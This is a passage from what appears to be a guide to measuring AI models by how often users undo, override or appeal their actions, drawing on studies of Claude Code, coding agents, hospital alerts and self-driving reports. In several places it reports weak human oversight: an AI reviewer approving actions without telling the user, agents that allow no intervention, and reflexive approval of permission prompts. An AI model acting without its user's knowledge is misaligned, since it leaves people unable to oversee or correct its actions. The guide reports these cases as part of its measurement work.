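The Stanford study by Shao and colleagues is the largest and most recent attempt to classify such exchanges. It covers 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April 25 to May 9, 2026. Claude answered a fixed set of questions about each conversation, including whether it contained any "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", and answered yes to that question for 49.7% of them.

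Claude then judged whether the friction had been productive, meaning it led to clarification, deeper understanding or a better result. It was productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of cases where they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request worked less well, with 19.8% of those cases unproductive. Counting every correction as a failure would therefore penalise some of the most useful sessions, so the log needs a second field for whether the problem was resolved.

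The figure of "about half" is rough. The Stanford researchers tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. Claude's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until all ten matched. Ten is a small sample, and a test on the same examples used for tuning is bound to look good. The researchers could not check the answers on the real data because they received only totals and descriptions of groups. Anthropic, which ran the analysis, reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. The 49.7% is also not a rate of user objections, because the definition of friction is broad enough to include a wrong answer that the user never noticed.

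Chat logs also don't record what users do after the chat ends. Shao and colleagues found that users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones, but noted that users may edit the text later. For Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, researchers listed 24 behaviours that make AI use safe and effective, but they could observe only 11 of them in conversations with Claude.

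### Asking why at the moment of undoing

An undo shows that someone wanted a different outcome, but not why. Yocco suggests following each reversal with a short prompt that asks whether the action was factually incorrect, lacked context, or was something the user preferred to handle manually. The user can answer with one click, and the team can then distinguish the assistant's errors from tasks that users prefer to do themselves, such as choosing a seat.

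The traveller who moved to the 12:50 flight would find no suitable option. The list needs to include "my plans changed" and "something better came up", or people will pick a reason that doesn't quite fit. Reasons can vary widely, as in Anthropic's data on interruptions of its programming agent, Claude Code. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

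The prompt should appear after the undo has taken effect, so that it doesn't delay the repair, and users must be able to skip it. The report should include the number of skipped prompts. Suppose 17 travellers undo an action and 11 answer the prompt, five of whom say the assistant was wrong. Then an error caused at least 5 of the 17 reversals (29%), and could have caused as many as 11 (65%) if all six travellers who skipped the prompt had also found one. Reporting "5 out of 11" assumes that the people who skipped resemble those who answered, but annoyed users may well be the most likely to skip.

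### Auditing a random sample of untouched actions

Reason prompts reach only people who undo something. To learn about untouched actions, a team has to check a random sample of them. In the earlier example, travellers undid 17 of 680 actions. Under Yocco's rule, the other 663 would count as accepted, giving an acceptance rate of 97.5%.

Suppose the team draws 100 of the 663 and finds eight mistakes, such as a message sent to the wrong hotel or a refund request that never went through. At that rate, all 663 would include about 53 undetected mistakes, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 100. Even if all 17 reversals corrected real errors, users caught only about 17 of 70, or a quarter. The audit gives the team a reason to examine how the assistant handles hotels and refunds, even though the low number of reversals looked reassuring.

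In an audit, the reviewer should check whether the action was correct and ask the user whether they knew about it and would have wanted it, since a correct booking can still be unwelcome. These questions may prompt the user to undo the action, so any reversal that follows an audit should be marked in the log and excluded from the ordinary reversal rate.

A simple random sample will contain few of the actions that matter most. Claude classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study as irreversible, so an audit of 1,000 random actions at that rate would include about eight. It is better to sample each stakes level separately and check a larger share of the serious actions. To estimate the overall error rate, the analyst weights each level's error rate by that level's share of all actions. If 1% of actions are high-stakes with a 10% error rate, and the other 99% have a 4% error rate,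 the overall rate is 4.06%, regardless of how many of each kind the team audited.

Another AI model can help with the audit by sorting the sample, but people should check at least some of the actions it passes as correct, because it can miss errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and asked a model to improve each answer, once with a hint from a simulated user and once without. They then took the cases in which only the version with the hint had fixed the error, and asked a strong AI judge which version was better. When the larger of the two models they tested had written the improved answers, the judge chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

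### Privacy limits

The example log shows where the traveller will be that night and whom they write to. OpenTelemetry's conventions include warnings that logged messages are likely to contain personal data, and they allow software to filter or shorten them. A team can calculate nearly every rate in this section from structured fields alone, so it can leave out message text by default and, with the user's permission, keep it briefly for the few actions it audits. The hotel clerk and the human assistant never agreed to be logged, which is another reason to store "message to hotel" instead of the message's text.

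A team that publishes breakdowns of its data needs to do more than remove names. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the safeguards behind the Stanford data, which include dropping any group with too few conversations or accounts. Readers can still work out some small numbers by subtraction. If a table lists 100 conversations as 70% low frustration and 29% medium, the one it leaves out must be high. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed, though they linked one group to a particular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

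Stronger privacy makes the measurements harder to check. The Stanford researchers could not read any conversations to check whether those labeled "friction" fit their definition. A company studying its own assistant can avoid this problem by asking a few hundred users for permission to read their full logs, then comparing the automatic labels with what those users say happened. Volunteers may be more careful or more enthusiastic than other users, so the team should compare the volunteers' reversal and override rates with everyone else's.

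## Reversal rate: how often the assistant's work is undone

A team with an event log can calculate the reversal rate for any observation window. For a window of *w* days, it takes the reversible actions that the assistant executed at least *w* days ago and finds the share that someone undid in time:

reversal rate = actions undone within *w* days ÷ reversible actions executed at least *w* days ago

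The formula leaves out irreversible actions because nobody can undo them, so including them would count each one as a success. Yocco instead divides by all actions performed. In the earlier example of 170 flight errands, travellers undid 17 of 680 actions, or 2.5%. But two of the four steps in each errand, the refund request and the emailed itinerary, can't be undone. For the other two steps, the rate is 17 out of 340, or 5%. If all 17 travellers changed their flight, the rate for bookings alone is 17 out of 170, or 10%. Adding a text message to every errand would lower Yocco's rate from 2.5% to 2% without improving the bookings.

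A report should list irreversible actions separately, with their number and the error rate found in an audit. There may be few of them (0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's study), but one payment to the wrong account can do more damage than a hundred misplaced calendar entries. If the recipient agrees to return the money, the log should record a repair but still class the payment as irreversible, because recovering it depended on the recipient's goodwill. Some other actions can be undone only for a limited time. Yocco recommends showing users the deadline, for instance "Undo available for 15 minutes". A low reversal rate for these actions may partly reflect how little time users had to undo them.

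People can undo an assistant's work in several ways:

| Kind of reversal | In the flight errand | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full undo | The traveller cancels the new flight and stays at home | A cancellation linked to the booking |
| Partial edit | The traveller keeps the flight but changes the seat | One changed field in the same booking |
| Redoing by hand | The traveller phones the airline and moves to another flight | A new booking, made by the user, that replaces the assistant's |
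| Reversal by a third party | The employer's travel office cancels the ticket because it costs too much | A cancellation under someone else's name |

The headline rate should include full undos and work redone by hand, since the assistant's result is gone in both cases. It should also include reversals by third parties, but these should be counted separately as well, because a traveller whose ticket was cancelled by someone else may have been happy with it. Partial edits need their own rate because they range from small changes, such as choosing a different seat on a booked flight, to near-total rewrites, such as replacing nine sentences of a ten-sentence email.

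A threshold can separate small edits from rewrites. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed AI-written code after software projects had merged it. Under their simplest definition, a line no longer counted as surviving after a one-character edit, so they also recorded when people had changed 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the lines in a block. The comparison between AI and human code was much the same at every threshold. A team measuring emails or reports could set similar thresholds for the share of words changed.

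### How long to wait

Suppose an assistant carries out 1,000 reversible actions. Users undo 20 of them within a day and another 30 by day 30. The reversal rate is 2% over one day and 5% over 30 days, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the time window is stated.

A time-to-reversal curve plots the share of actions that people have undone against the time since the action. The 2% and the 5% are both points on this curve, which also shows whether reversals have mostly stopped by day 30.

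Recent actions complicate the curve. Suppose that only 500 of the 1,000 actions are at least 30 days old, and the assistant carried out the other 500 yesterday. Users undid 10 from each group within a day, and have since undone 15 more of the older ones. Dividing all 35 reversals by 1,000 gives 3.5%, which is too low because users have had only one day to undo the newer actions. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which uses each action for as long as anyone has observed it:

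1. The team has observed all 1,000 actions for a day, and 980 of them (98%) lasted that long.
2. It has observed only the older group from day 1 to day 30. Of the 490 older actions that survived the first day, 475 (96.9%) lasted until day 30.
3. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.98 × 0.969 = 0.95, so the estimated reversal rate at 30 days is 5%.

A simpler method is to drop the newer actions and divide 25 by 500, which also gives 5% but discards half the data about the first day. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) used both methods to study how often AI-written code needs a later fix. Requiring a full 30 days of observation excluded a third of the study's 6,774 merged changes, including about half of those by Claude Code. Both methods assume that newer actions will be undone at the same rate as older ones, which may be wrong if the company has just released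 a new version of the assistant.

A longer window can also change which actions are in the sample. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared human code with code by Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer. It used a hazard ratio, which compares how likely two groups of lines are to be changed at any given moment. Devin's ratio was 0.90, so its lines lasted slightly longer than human ones. When the researchers required eight months of observation, the ratio rose to 1.70, and Devin's code seemed to be changed much sooner than human code. The requirement had excluded 61.7% of Devin's lines, mostly from one very large change that people rarely edited afterwards. When the researchers followed the same reduced sample for only 150 days, the ratio was 1.72, so the longer observation had almost no effect.

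Some events, such as the departure of a booked flight, end the chance to undo an action. Statisticians call these competing risks. Suppose an assistant books 100 flights. In the first week, travellers undo 4 bookings and 56 flights depart. In the second week, travellers undo 4 of the remaining 40, for a total reversal rate of 8%. An analyst who treats the departed flights as unobserved after the first week would multiply 96% by 90% to get 86.4% not undone, and report a reversal rate of 13.6%. That is roughly the rate one would expect if no flight ever departed. A cumulative incidence curve gives the correct 8% because it keeps the departed flights in the denominator.

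The best window for counting reversals depends on when users are likely to discover a problem. For a calendar entry, it should run at least until the meeting is over, and for a purchase, until the return period ends. A team can use the one-day rate as an early warning but wait for the rate over the full window before judging a new version.

### How much AI-written code gets undone

Most public data on reversals comes from programming, because the software that stores a project's code records every later change. Reported rates range from under 1% to about 40%, depending largely on what the researchers counted.

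The strictest measure counts whole changes that a project later reverts. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) covers an agent's work on the core of .NET, the company's programming platform. Maintainers reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). With so few reverts, the 95% interval for the agent runs from about 0.2% to 1.6%, so its true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the comparison figure to twice that figure. Microsoft found reverts by searching titles for the word "revert", which may miss some. It also gave the agent narrower tasks than people chose for themselves. Programmers used other AI tools for many of the "non-agent" changes. More than half the agent's proposals date from January 2026 or later, so many of the merged changes had been in use for less than three months.

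*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,580 changes proposed by agents and found that 2.66% contained a reverting commit, meaning a saved edit that cancels an earlier one. The rate was 0.7% for OpenAI's Codex and 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. A programmer can revert part of a proposal before the project merges it, so Copilot's 7.6% may be compatible with Microsoft's 0.6% for the same product. The researchers read 500 reverting commits and attributed 22% to code that did not work correctly and another 22% to side effects or overengineering. Most of the rest concerned code quality, dependencies on other software and similar problems, which suggests that even in programming, people often undo work that runs.

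A broader measure counts later fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of AI-written changes were followed within 30 days by a fix that touched the same file. When human reviewers and an AI judge checked whether each fix repaired that particular change, the figure fell to 4.5%. A team that infers reversals from later fixes to the same file could therefore count about five times too many.

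The broadest measure counts every changed or deleted line. The table compares these definitions using fix rates from the period for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had both AI and human data.

| Source | What counts as undone | Time since merging | AI agents | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The project reverts the whole change | Up to ten months | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A later fix repairs this change | 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
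| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Any later fix touches the same file | 30 days | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Someone changes or deletes a line | 14 days | 8.3% (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code); 12.0% (Devin) | 9.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Someone changes or deletes a line | At least five months | 28.0% | 34.5% |

It is unclear whether projects undo AI-written code more often than human code. Within the same projects, AI-written changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix compared with human changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 projects for about a year and found that AI-written and human code changed at similar rates overall, but AI-written code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found that code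 from supervised agents, mainly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under most methods, and they detected no reliable difference for Devin.

The finding about corrective changes depends partly on how they are labeled. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, AI-written code had a 32% lower corrective rate with labels based on keywords in the commit message, and a 37% higher rate with labels from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human labels far better than the keywords did, so the higher estimate deserves more weight. AI-written code probably needed somewhat more bug fixing in 2025, but the evidence isn't strong. Most of these data also predate the agents of late 2026.

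The studies of who repairs AI-written code counted different changes, so their results are not directly comparable. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only fixes for a specific fault, and found that the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues counted every later modification, including new features, and found that people made 87.7% of those commits. A team that wants to know how much work its assistant leaves for people should count every later modification, as Rahman and colleagues did.

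Programmers discard far more code before it becomes part of a project. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit. People deleted about 30%. Agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically because the user had objected and told them to try again, so a log should also record who asked for a change.

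Repair work can also grow while the reversal rate stays stable. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written by Schulz for the company that makes the programming tool Cursor, summarises a University of Chicago study of the tool. Organisations merged 39% more changes after Cursor's agent became the default, and the revert rate did not change significantly. At a constant rate, 39% more changes means 39% more reverts.

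A raw count of reversals can make work seem to be undone more often than it is, because it ignores how much work was produced. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that heavy AI users produced nine times as much "churn", code that people soon change or remove, as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. If a non-user writes 10 lines that churn and 90 that last, the churn rate is 10%. A heavy user would then write 90 lines that churn and between 360 and 900 that last. The churn rate would be 20% with 360 durable lines and 9% with 900. GitClear, which sells software for analysing code, notes that the figures partly reflect which programmers choose to use AI most.

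### Testing the 5% rule

Yocco proposes that a company disable automation for any task in which users undo more than 5% of the actions, though he describes his targets as benchmarks to adjust for the risk involved. The rule is easy to apply, and because it measures each task separately, thousands of harmless calendar entries can't hide a problem with bookings. But it needs a time window and a minimum number of actions.

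If users undo 3 of 40 actions, the rate is 7.5% and the rule says to disable the task. The 95% Wilson interval, a close relative of the adjusted Wald interval, runs from about 2.6% to 19.9%, so the long-run rate may well be below 5%. If users undo 300 of 4,000, the rate is again 7.5%, but the interval runs from about 6.7% to 8.4%. For an observed rate *p* from *n* actions, the two ends of the interval are:

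(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With 40 actions, the rule makes frequent mistakes in both directions. A task with a true reversal rate of 3% has about a 12% chance of exceeding the threshold, while a task with a true rate of 8% has about a 37% chance of passing. Repeated checks make false alarms much more likely. If a team applies the rule to a fresh batch of 40 actions every week, the 3% task has about a 96% chance of exceeding 5% at least once in six months. (These figures assume independent actions.)

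A better rule for low-stakes tasks is to disable automation only when the whole interval lies above 5%, and otherwise to keep collecting data. For serious actions, the team could let the assistant act alone only once the whole interval lies below the team's limit. Even with no reversals, it takes 73 actions for the upper end of the Wilson interval to fall below 5%.

The team should read the reasons for the reversals before disabling a feature. If most travellers changed their flight because a better seat opened up later, turning off automatic booking would slow them down and prevent few mistakes. If the assistant keeps choosing flights that land too late, having it ask for confirmation before booking may solve the problem without removing the feature.

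### Weighting reversals by harm

Suppose assistants A and B each take 1,000 reversible actions. Users undo 40 of A's actions, all calendar entries that take a minute each to correct. They undo 10 of B's, of which five are calendar entries and five are supplier orders that take two hours each to cancel and reorder. A's reversal rate is 4% and B's is 1%, but repairing A's mistakes takes 40 minutes and repairing B's takes 605.

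A harm-weighted rate multiplies each reversal by its cost, adds up the results and divides by the number of actions:

harm per action = sum of the costs of the undone actions ÷ number of reversible actions

In this example, repairs average 0.04 minutes per action for A and about 0.6 for B. Minutes and money are the easiest units to defend. Other harms, such as embarrassment in front of a client, need a scale that someone has chosen, and the team should set the weights before it sees the results. It should also check how far the weights could change without altering the conclusion. B remains worse than A as long as a supplier order takes more than seven minutes to repair, so the two-hour estimate doesn't need to be exact.

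The weighted figure is best reported alongside the unweighted rate, because one very harmful reversal can dominate it. It also covers only harm that people noticed and could undo. For irreversible actions, a team can multiply the error rate from its audit by the average harm per error and report the result separately.

### Reversals on appeal

People affected by some automated decisions can't undo them but can appeal, such as when an insurer's software denies a claim or a social media platform's software removes a post. Companies and journalists often quote the share of appeals that succeed, which readers can easily mistake for the share of decisions that were wrong.

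Suppose software denies 1,000 insurance claims and 200 of the denials are wrong. Only 60 people appeal, 50 of whom had their claims wrongly denied. The reviewer overturns 45 of those 50 denials and one of the 10 correct ones. That is 77% of the appealed denials (46 of 60) and 4.6% of all denials, while the true error rate is 20%. The 77% is too high because people with a strong case were more likely to appeal, and the 4.6% is too low because most people with a wrongly denied claim didn't appeal.

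The success rate of appeals can even rise as the appeals process gets worse. Imagine a platform that removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. Its reviewers restore 95% of the wrongly removed posts that reach them and mistakenly restore 2% of the others. If appealing takes one click, 4,000 people might appeal, including 400 whose posts were wrongly removed. The reviewers restore 452 posts, so 11% of appeals succeed. If the platform then replaces the button with a long form, perhaps only 200 people appeal, including 120 whose posts were wrongly removed. The reviewers restore 116 posts, and the success rate rises to 58%. The moderation software is the same in both cases, but far fewer people get their posts back under the second system.

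A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong on the information available. A patient may win by sending a medical record that the insurer had never received. A reviewer may also repeat the software's mistake, particularly if the reviewer is the same model reading the same file. And appeals mostly reveal wrongful refusals, because people rarely appeal when an insurer pays them too much.

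To estimate the true error rate, the company needs an independent audit of a random sample of all decisions, including the ones nobody appealed. It can still use appeals to find specific faults quickly. A report on appeals should state how many decisions there were, how many people appealed and how many succeeded.

### Hidden undo buttons and safe experiments

A low reversal rate may only mean that users can't find the undo button or don't think a reversal is worth the fee. To check this, the team can run a usability test in which participants try to reverse a clearly wrong action, and record how many succeed and how long they take. If only 60% succeed, an observed reversal rate of 2% suggests that users wanted to undo about 3.3% of actions (2% ÷ 0.6). This correction is rough because people at home may try harder than test participants or give up sooner. The log can provide further clues,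 such as users who open the list of past actions and leave without changing anything, or who contact customer support soon afterwards.

Users may also undo little of the assistant's work because they rarely check it. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of agent-written code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. They could not tell whether the code was better or the users were less careful. Xia and Miller found that each increase of 10 percentage points in a project's share of changes merged without review was associated with about a 6% higher maintenance burden from AI-written code. This is a correlation between projects, but it is a reason to look at how much users check before praising a low reversal rate.

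A high reversal rate can be harmless when actions are easy to undo. A designer might ask an assistant to try three layouts on a page, then keep one and undo the other two. The reversal rate is 67%, even though the assistant did what the designer wanted. A programmer may likewise let an agent attempt a difficult change and discard the result after learning what makes it difficult. When the user has asked for alternatives, the team should log these actions as trials and leave them out of the headline rate.

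A user's next actions can help show whether an undo was an experiment or a response to a failure. A user who undoes a booking and then switches automatic booking off was probably not experimenting. Yocco suggests tracking the share of users who let the assistant act autonomously within seven days of successfully using "Undo". If that share is high, the undo button may be making people more willing to delegate. But keen users probably try more features of every kind, so the team could check by comparing users who had undone something with similar users who had not.

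## Manual override rate: how often users take over

An override, unlike a reversal, happens before the assistant has finished acting. Published override rates range from 3% to 96%, and much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

### Four events and their denominators

People use the word "override" for at least four events, and each needs its own formula.

| Event | In the flight errand | Rate |
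|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a proposal | The traveller clicks "Handle it Myself" | Plans rejected ÷ plans shown |
| Editing a proposal | The traveller swaps the 2:30 flight for a later one and approves the rest | Plans approved with changes ÷ plans shown |
| Interrupting a running action | The traveller presses stop after two of the four steps | Runs stopped ÷ runs the user could have stopped |
| Taking the task back for good | The traveller switches rebooking off and books by hand from then on | Users who withdrew the task and hadn't returned it by the end of the period ÷ users who delegated it at the start |

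Suppose 100 employees let an assistant handle their disrupted flights, and over three months it shows them 400 plans. They approve 280 unchanged, edit 40, reject 60 and leave 20 unanswered. The rejection rate is 15% and the edit rate is 10%. Of the 320 plans that go ahead, employees stop 16 partway, so the interruption rate is 5%. By the end of the three months, 8 employees have switched the feature off, a withdrawal rate of 8%.

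Dividing the 124 events by the 400 plans gives 31%, a figure with no clear meaning. It counts some people twice, once for rejecting a plan and again for leaving, and it divides a number of users by a number of plans. The 20 unanswered plans need a separate value, as in the event log.

Withdrawals also distort the other rates. If the eight employees who left had received 32 plans and rejected 24 of them, the remaining 92 rejected 36 of 368. The rejection rate could then fall from 15% to under 10% next quarter only because the least satisfied users have left. Yocco suggests tracking "setting churn", the number of changes to the autonomy setting per active user each month. This counts more than withdrawals, because users also change the setting to give the assistant more freedom, and it misses people who stop using the assistant without changing the setting.

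Many objections come after the assistant has finished, so none of the four rates includes them. In the programming sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user message and the agent's next stop. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure. An AI model assigned those labels, so the 45.7% is approximate. Still, counting every objection instead of only interruptions would raise the reported rate for these users from about 5% to about 50%.

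### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is the largest study of interruptions. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users also let Claude run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

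Anthropic explains both the interruption rate and the approval figures by a change in how people supervise the agent as they get to know it. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the permission prompt, which is logged as a rejection. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off has to stop Claude while it is working, which is logged as an interruption. This is why the interruption rate alone can suggest that users are becoming less satisfied when the approval figures suggest that they are becoming more confident.

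This explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings encourage newcomers to approve each step. The sample is also selective, because it covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day, and people who disliked the tool had probably stopped using it long before that point.

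The reasons for interrupting are mixed as well. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the commonest reasons were these:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
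| To change the requirements | 5% |

The interruptions in the last three rows, 19% of the total, needn't involve any fault by the agent. The largest category combines corrections of mistakes with facts that Claude couldn't have known, so readers can't tell what share of interruptions followed an error.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Anthropic estimates that Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. This fall doesn't contradict the rise among customers, because it was measured per session within one company and the rise was measured per turn, but either figure alone could mislead.

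Outside Anthropic, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In Anthropic's data, Claude paused to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns. The two studies cover different periods and populations, and probably use different definitions of a question.

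### Why Claude Code has no single override rate

Claude Code asks users to approve permission prompts, which each cover one command or file change, and plans, which set out how it would do a whole task. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A plan is easier to disagree with than a permission prompt, because it involves choices about the goal and the method. Plans also appear less often, so users have more reason to read them. A rejected plan may soon lead to a better one, but the 39% figure doesn't show how often that happened. Users see dozens of permission prompts, mostly for routine commands. Anthropic suspects that many users approve them by reflex, and tested this by planting dangerous commands. That experiment concerns whether users' decisions were right.

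Pooling permission prompts and plans would produce a rate that depends mainly on how many prompts the software shows. Suppose users reject 30 of 1,000 permission prompts and 39 of 100 plans. The pooled rate is 69 out of 1,100, or 6.3%. Users then tell the software to stop asking about common commands, which leaves 200 prompts, and they still reject 3% of them. The pooled rate rises to 45 out of 300, or 15%, although the rejection rates for prompts and plans haven't changed.

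As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. The 97% approval rate excludes all actions that ran without a prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave an earlier rate of 93%. The share of prompts that users refuse therefore fell from 7% to 3% in under five months, but better proposals, less attention from users or a different set of prompts could each explain the drop.

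The denominator changed again on August 14, 2026, when new sessions on individual and team plans began starting in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. Prompts that still reach a user will tend to come from unusually risky work, so the rejection rate may well rise even if Claude improves. Blocks by the reviewing model need to be counted separately from manual overrides, because no user made the decision. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions contained such a block.

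Comparisons between products are harder still. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode lead to at least one "interruption", meaning that the agent interrupted the user. Because Cursor uses the term this way and counts chats, its figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 5% to 9% of turns.

Some products make overriding impossible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent gave users no way to intervene once a task was running, so their interruption rate is zero by design. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which tested five commercial agents, found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could not approve or refuse its actions. It also found that Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action without telling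 the user, for example when creating an email draft. Counting every approved action under that setting as a human decision would overstate how often users agreed.

### What hospitals learned from dismissed alerts

Hospitals have measured overrides for more than 20 years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the warning. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates for these warnings of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

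If users rejected 87% of a travel assistant's plans, its maker would probably withdraw it. Hospitals tolerate similar override rates for alerts because designers set the software to warn too often, since a missed warning can do serious harm. Even so, alerts can be far too frequent. At one large academic medical centre, the software showed 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%.

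Doctors often have good reasons to override alerts. The review *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* lists several, including that the doctor already knows the risk, is monitoring the combined effect, or intends it. Other alerts reach the wrong person or come at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears when a physician opens a patient's medication list before the pharmacists have finished their part, so the physician can only dismiss it, however good the advice is.

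An override can also mean that the user wants to postpone acting on an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 59.6%. In 650 of those overrides (88%), they chose one of three reasons from a menu: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are all sensible next steps, though choosing one doesn't prove that the doctor followed it up. Another 182 times, doctors clicked "Remind me next visit". The researchers counted these deferrals separately, and including them would have raised the override rate to 74%.

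Even justified overrides are dangerous when they are frequent, because they become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians used to dismissing false alarms may overlook true ones. Removing useless alerts would help, but physicians disagree about which ones are useless. Researchers have trained software to predict which alerts doctors will override, with 91% to 96% accuracy. A filter built on those predictions would also hide any important warnings that doctors wrongly dismiss, and a company that trains its assistant on users' rejections runs the same risk.

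Override rates can be low. In a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia, *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* found override rates of 22% in emergency care, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients. Many of these alerts concerned maximum doses, and users may be able to resolve those just by entering a lower dose, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that the software was better than elsewhere.

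### What went wrong with self-driving disengagements

Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as either the system switching off because it had detected a failure or a test driver taking control because safety required it. The California DMV (2026) published the last annual set of reports in February, covering more than 9 million test miles.

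Journalists and campaigners used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, lists Nuro at less than 700 miles, Waymo at nearly 20,000 and Zoox at 60,000. Zoox's figure is about three times Waymo's, but only test vehicles had to report, so Waymo's figure leaves out its commercial service, which had carried passengers for tens of millions of miles.

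Disengagement rates also depend on routes. Claims Journal (2020) noted that safety drivers take over more often in congested cities than on highways. Suppose two companies use identical software that disengages once every 10,000 miles on highways and once every 500 miles in cities. One company does 90% of its driving on highways and gets about 3,450 miles per disengagement. The other does 90% in cities and gets about 550. Route choice alone produces this sixfold gap. The gap between Nuro and Waymo is nearly thirtyfold, so it may well reflect a real difference, but the counts can't establish how large that difference is.

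Companies also had no common standard for when a safety driver should take over. A company that tells its drivers to take control at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and its cars may be safer as a result. Ranking companies by disengagements rewards telling drivers to wait. A target for low override rates would likewise reward a software company for discouraging its users from taking over.

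California ended the requirement on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) replaces the single count with separate reports on system failures, sudden braking, immobilized vehicles and miles travelled, with different duties for test and commercial vehicles. An immobilization report includes how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Some information is lost, because a test driver's takeover out of caution, with no system failure, no longer has to be reported. But the events that remain have clearer meanings, and the mileage data can be used to calculate their rates.

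### Testing the 10% trigger

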